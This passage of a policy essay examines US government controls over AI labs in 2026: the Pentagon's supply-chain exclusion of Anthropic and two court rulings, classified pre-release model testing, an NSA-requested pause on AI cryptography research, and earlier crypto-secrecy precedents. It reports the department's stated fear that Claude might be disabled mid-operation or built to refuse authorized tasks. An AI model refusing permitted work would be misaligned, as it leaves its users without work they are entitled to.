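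Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, set out the department's reasons in a memo. He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, wanted a role in approving operations, become hostile in the press during the talks, and questioned a use of its technology during active operations. He feared that it might disable or alter Claude during a battle. Hegseth added that elected leaders, not technology executives, should decide how the armed forces fight. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, made a narrower argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He wrote that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that the military faces real uncertainty when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

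Anthropic replied that it had never tried to control particular military operations. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and it thought existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. It had also offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

### Two laws and two rulings

The department relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

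The first law grew out of a 2010 effort to protect military computer systems. It lets the Secretary exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Secretary must first consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress, but doesn't have to give the company advance notice. In March, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech and denied it a constitutional right to respond first. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its exclusion only through the lawsuit.

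The evidence in that case weakened the department's position. Anthropic could not access or change a model once the department had installed it, and the department and its cloud providers tested every version before use. The government stopped defending its claim about a back door and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. It also conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The day after the formal designation, Michael had written to the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The judge cited news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's new Mythos model in April.

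The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It normally requires an agency to give a company notice and a chance to respond before excluding it, but the agency can postpone both for urgent national security reasons. According to Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, the department chose this rarely used statute over the ordinary ways of ending a contract. An excluded company can petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the notice (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic did so on March 9.

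In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the prospect of courts managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. They acknowledged that it was difficult to decide what kind of urgency justifies "truncated statutory procedures", as quoted in NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

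On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the department. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorized. The department can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work, even though Anthropic won in California. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

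Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The court had not yet ruled on the request on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

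The evidence strongly favors Anthropic on whether it would interfere with a model already in use. The department has a better argument about future models, since tests can miss behavior that appears only in rare situations. But that is true of every lab's models, so it can't by itself justify excluding only Anthropic. The remaining issue is trust, on which the two courts differed about how far judges should defer to the Secretary.

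As Judge Lin said, the department was entitled to buy from someone else. An exclusion also stops other contractors from using the company in defense work. This one punished the company for disagreeing over contract terms, and the NISP has no sanction for that.

### Testing models before release

The government also examines unreleased models with the labs' cooperation. In August 2024, the Commerce Department institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test new models before and after release.

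Some of this testing has to happen in classified settings, even when the model is not classified. A tester checking whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon has to know which answers are correct, and those answers can be Restricted Data. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Claude in a classified setting in 2024. The lab supplies the model, which the public can later use, and the government supplies the secret questions.

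These agreements bind companies that signed them, so they are closer to the consent-based NISP than an export order is. They are less informative about what happens when officials dislike a result. In August 2026, press reports described a largely unpublished government process for reviewing new models. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in December that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. The article doesn't identify the models or the legal power behind the decisions, and it likens the process to "a secret regulatory regime".

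Secrecy has advantages. A published refusal that explained how a model could break into power stations would be useful to anyone with a similar model. The NSA also has code-breakers and hackers whose methods are secret, and VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the staff and skill to test the best models this way. Labs may also report dangerous results more readily if they know the report will stay private.

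But secret criteria make it impossible for outsiders to tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked its maker. The dispute with Anthropic makes this a realistic worry. A lab can in principle refuse to cooperate, but it may need export licenses and government contracts from the same administration. If it quietly accepts a decision to block its model, no court will review that decision, and customers may never learn of it.

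### The pause in cryptography research

Much of the cryptography that protects bank transfers and private messages relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In 2026, AI labs made unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics of reversing these calculations. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation about it. According to VandeHei, they had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

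The administration then asked the labs to pause. Anthropic has held back such work since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). OpenAI also paused. The public learned of this piecemeal. According to Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026), The Information reported the news about OpenAI, the *New York Times* reported the NSA's role at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Reuters reported Google's pause, all within about a week.

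On December 2 the NSA publicly urged a quick move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards based on different mathematics. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new standards. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. The statement doesn't mention the pause.

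A request needs no legal basis, comes without formal notice and can't be appealed. The NSA is now considering firmer controls. According to Reuters, it has shown the companies proposed rules under which people in the AI industry would need government clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The agency would also see significant code-breaking results first, and the companies would limit how far their customers could use AI to search for weaknesses. In early December it was unclear whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

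The case for government control is stronger in cryptography than in most research. An attacker can use a published weakness at once, while replacing the affected encryption takes years. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the problem early, do not expect to finish replacing it in their own systems until the first half of 2027. A few months of secrecy also protects people with no connection to either company. Intelligence officials also feared that China would steal the work from labs that are responsible for their own security. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when", and VandeHei called the cooperation smart and proactive.

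Critics object mainly to stopping the research itself. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work Americans could not, and that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If those estimates are right, the pause has used up most of the lead. The joint statement itself cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

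A clearance rule would also divide research teams by nationality. Reuters' other source said some foreign cryptographers could lose the right to read their own results. An uncleared engineer could lose the same right under the Atomic Energy Act. No equivalent law covers cryptography, so the NSA would need another legal basis or the labs' agreement.

Keeping a known weakness secret while people replace the encryption is easier to justify than halting the search for others. Defenders need to know what else is broken, and the labs can look for weaknesses without publishing them. The NSA's best reply is that the labs may be unable to protect what they find. That concern supports better security around the research, and a halt only until that security exists.

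### Earlier attempts to control cryptography

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government impose secrecy on private work without a contract. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the government has no stake in it. An order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it repeatedly. Several thousand orders are in force. An inventor who disobeys can go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation.

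In 1978 the government imposed two such orders on civilian cryptographers. One covered a device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, and the other covered a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and three co-inventors in Seattle. Both cases caused a public outcry, and the government lifted the orders within months.

In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that presenting cryptography papers at a conference might violate export law, but the conference went ahead. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, later tried persuasion and sought talks with researchers. The American Council on Education set up a study group in 1980, which recommended the next year that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors didn't have to make them. Davida, a member of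 the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review threatened academic freedom.

This is the closest precedent for the proposed first look, but a request carries more weight now. In 1980, the NSA had to persuade many professors one at a time. Frontier AI research depends on a few companies' models and computers, so three executives can agree to a pause that binds hundreds of researchers without consulting them.

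In the 1990s the government's export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. For years companies could freely export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits, and in 1997 a graduate student broke such a key in under four hours. Prosecutors investigated the programmer Philip Zimmermann for nearly three years after his encryption program PGP spread abroad, but brought no charges. Another graduate student, Daniel Bernstein, sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and in 1999 an appeals panel ruled that the export licensing rules violated free speech. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the court could decide.

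Soghoian's objection fits the 1990s well, because foreign firms could sell strong encryption and anyone could copy a program once it was public. It fits the present less well because the government is now trying to contain unpublished weaknesses that only a few people know about, which is much more feasible, at least until someone else finds them.

### The tools compared with the NISP

| | Limited scope | Consent and exit | Independent review | Freedom of outsiders | Secrets kept |
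| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NISP | Mostly marked information, under published rules | Companies and employees agree and can leave | Hearings for most contractor employees, but courts defer on clearances | Mostly unaffected | Serious known losses, true rate unknown |
| June 2026 export order | Two models | None | Very limited in court | Customers lost access, Americans included | No public evidence |
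| Exclusion of Anthropic | Defense work, after a broader ban failed in court | Anthropic could refuse the terms, but at a high price | Two courts, with different results | Other contractors lost a supplier for defense work | Not its purpose |
| Review of unreleased models | Criteria largely unpublished | Agreements, under possible pressure | None known | The public may not learn what officials stopped | No public evidence |
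| Cryptography pause | One field, with unclear limits | A request that labs could refuse | None | Researchers elsewhere can continue | Methods still unpublished |

The NISP does better on the first four tests but is far slower. DCSA needed 18 months to clear Anthropic, and a government that learns of a new way to break encryption can't wait that long. An emergency may justify acting before a hearing, but it is harder to see why it would justify never holding one. The 2018 procurement law at least requires an agency that acts urgently to give notice and consider the company's answer as soon as practicable.

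The harshest of the four tools received the most scrutiny. Anthropic could challenge its exclusion because officials had put it in writing and cited a law. A lab that agrees to a request has no order to challenge, and the people affected by its decision are in an even weaker position. A foreign cryptographer whose employer halts a project at the NSA's suggestion would have to show that the government, rather than the employer, made the decision. The telephone customers who sued after September 11 had a similar problem.
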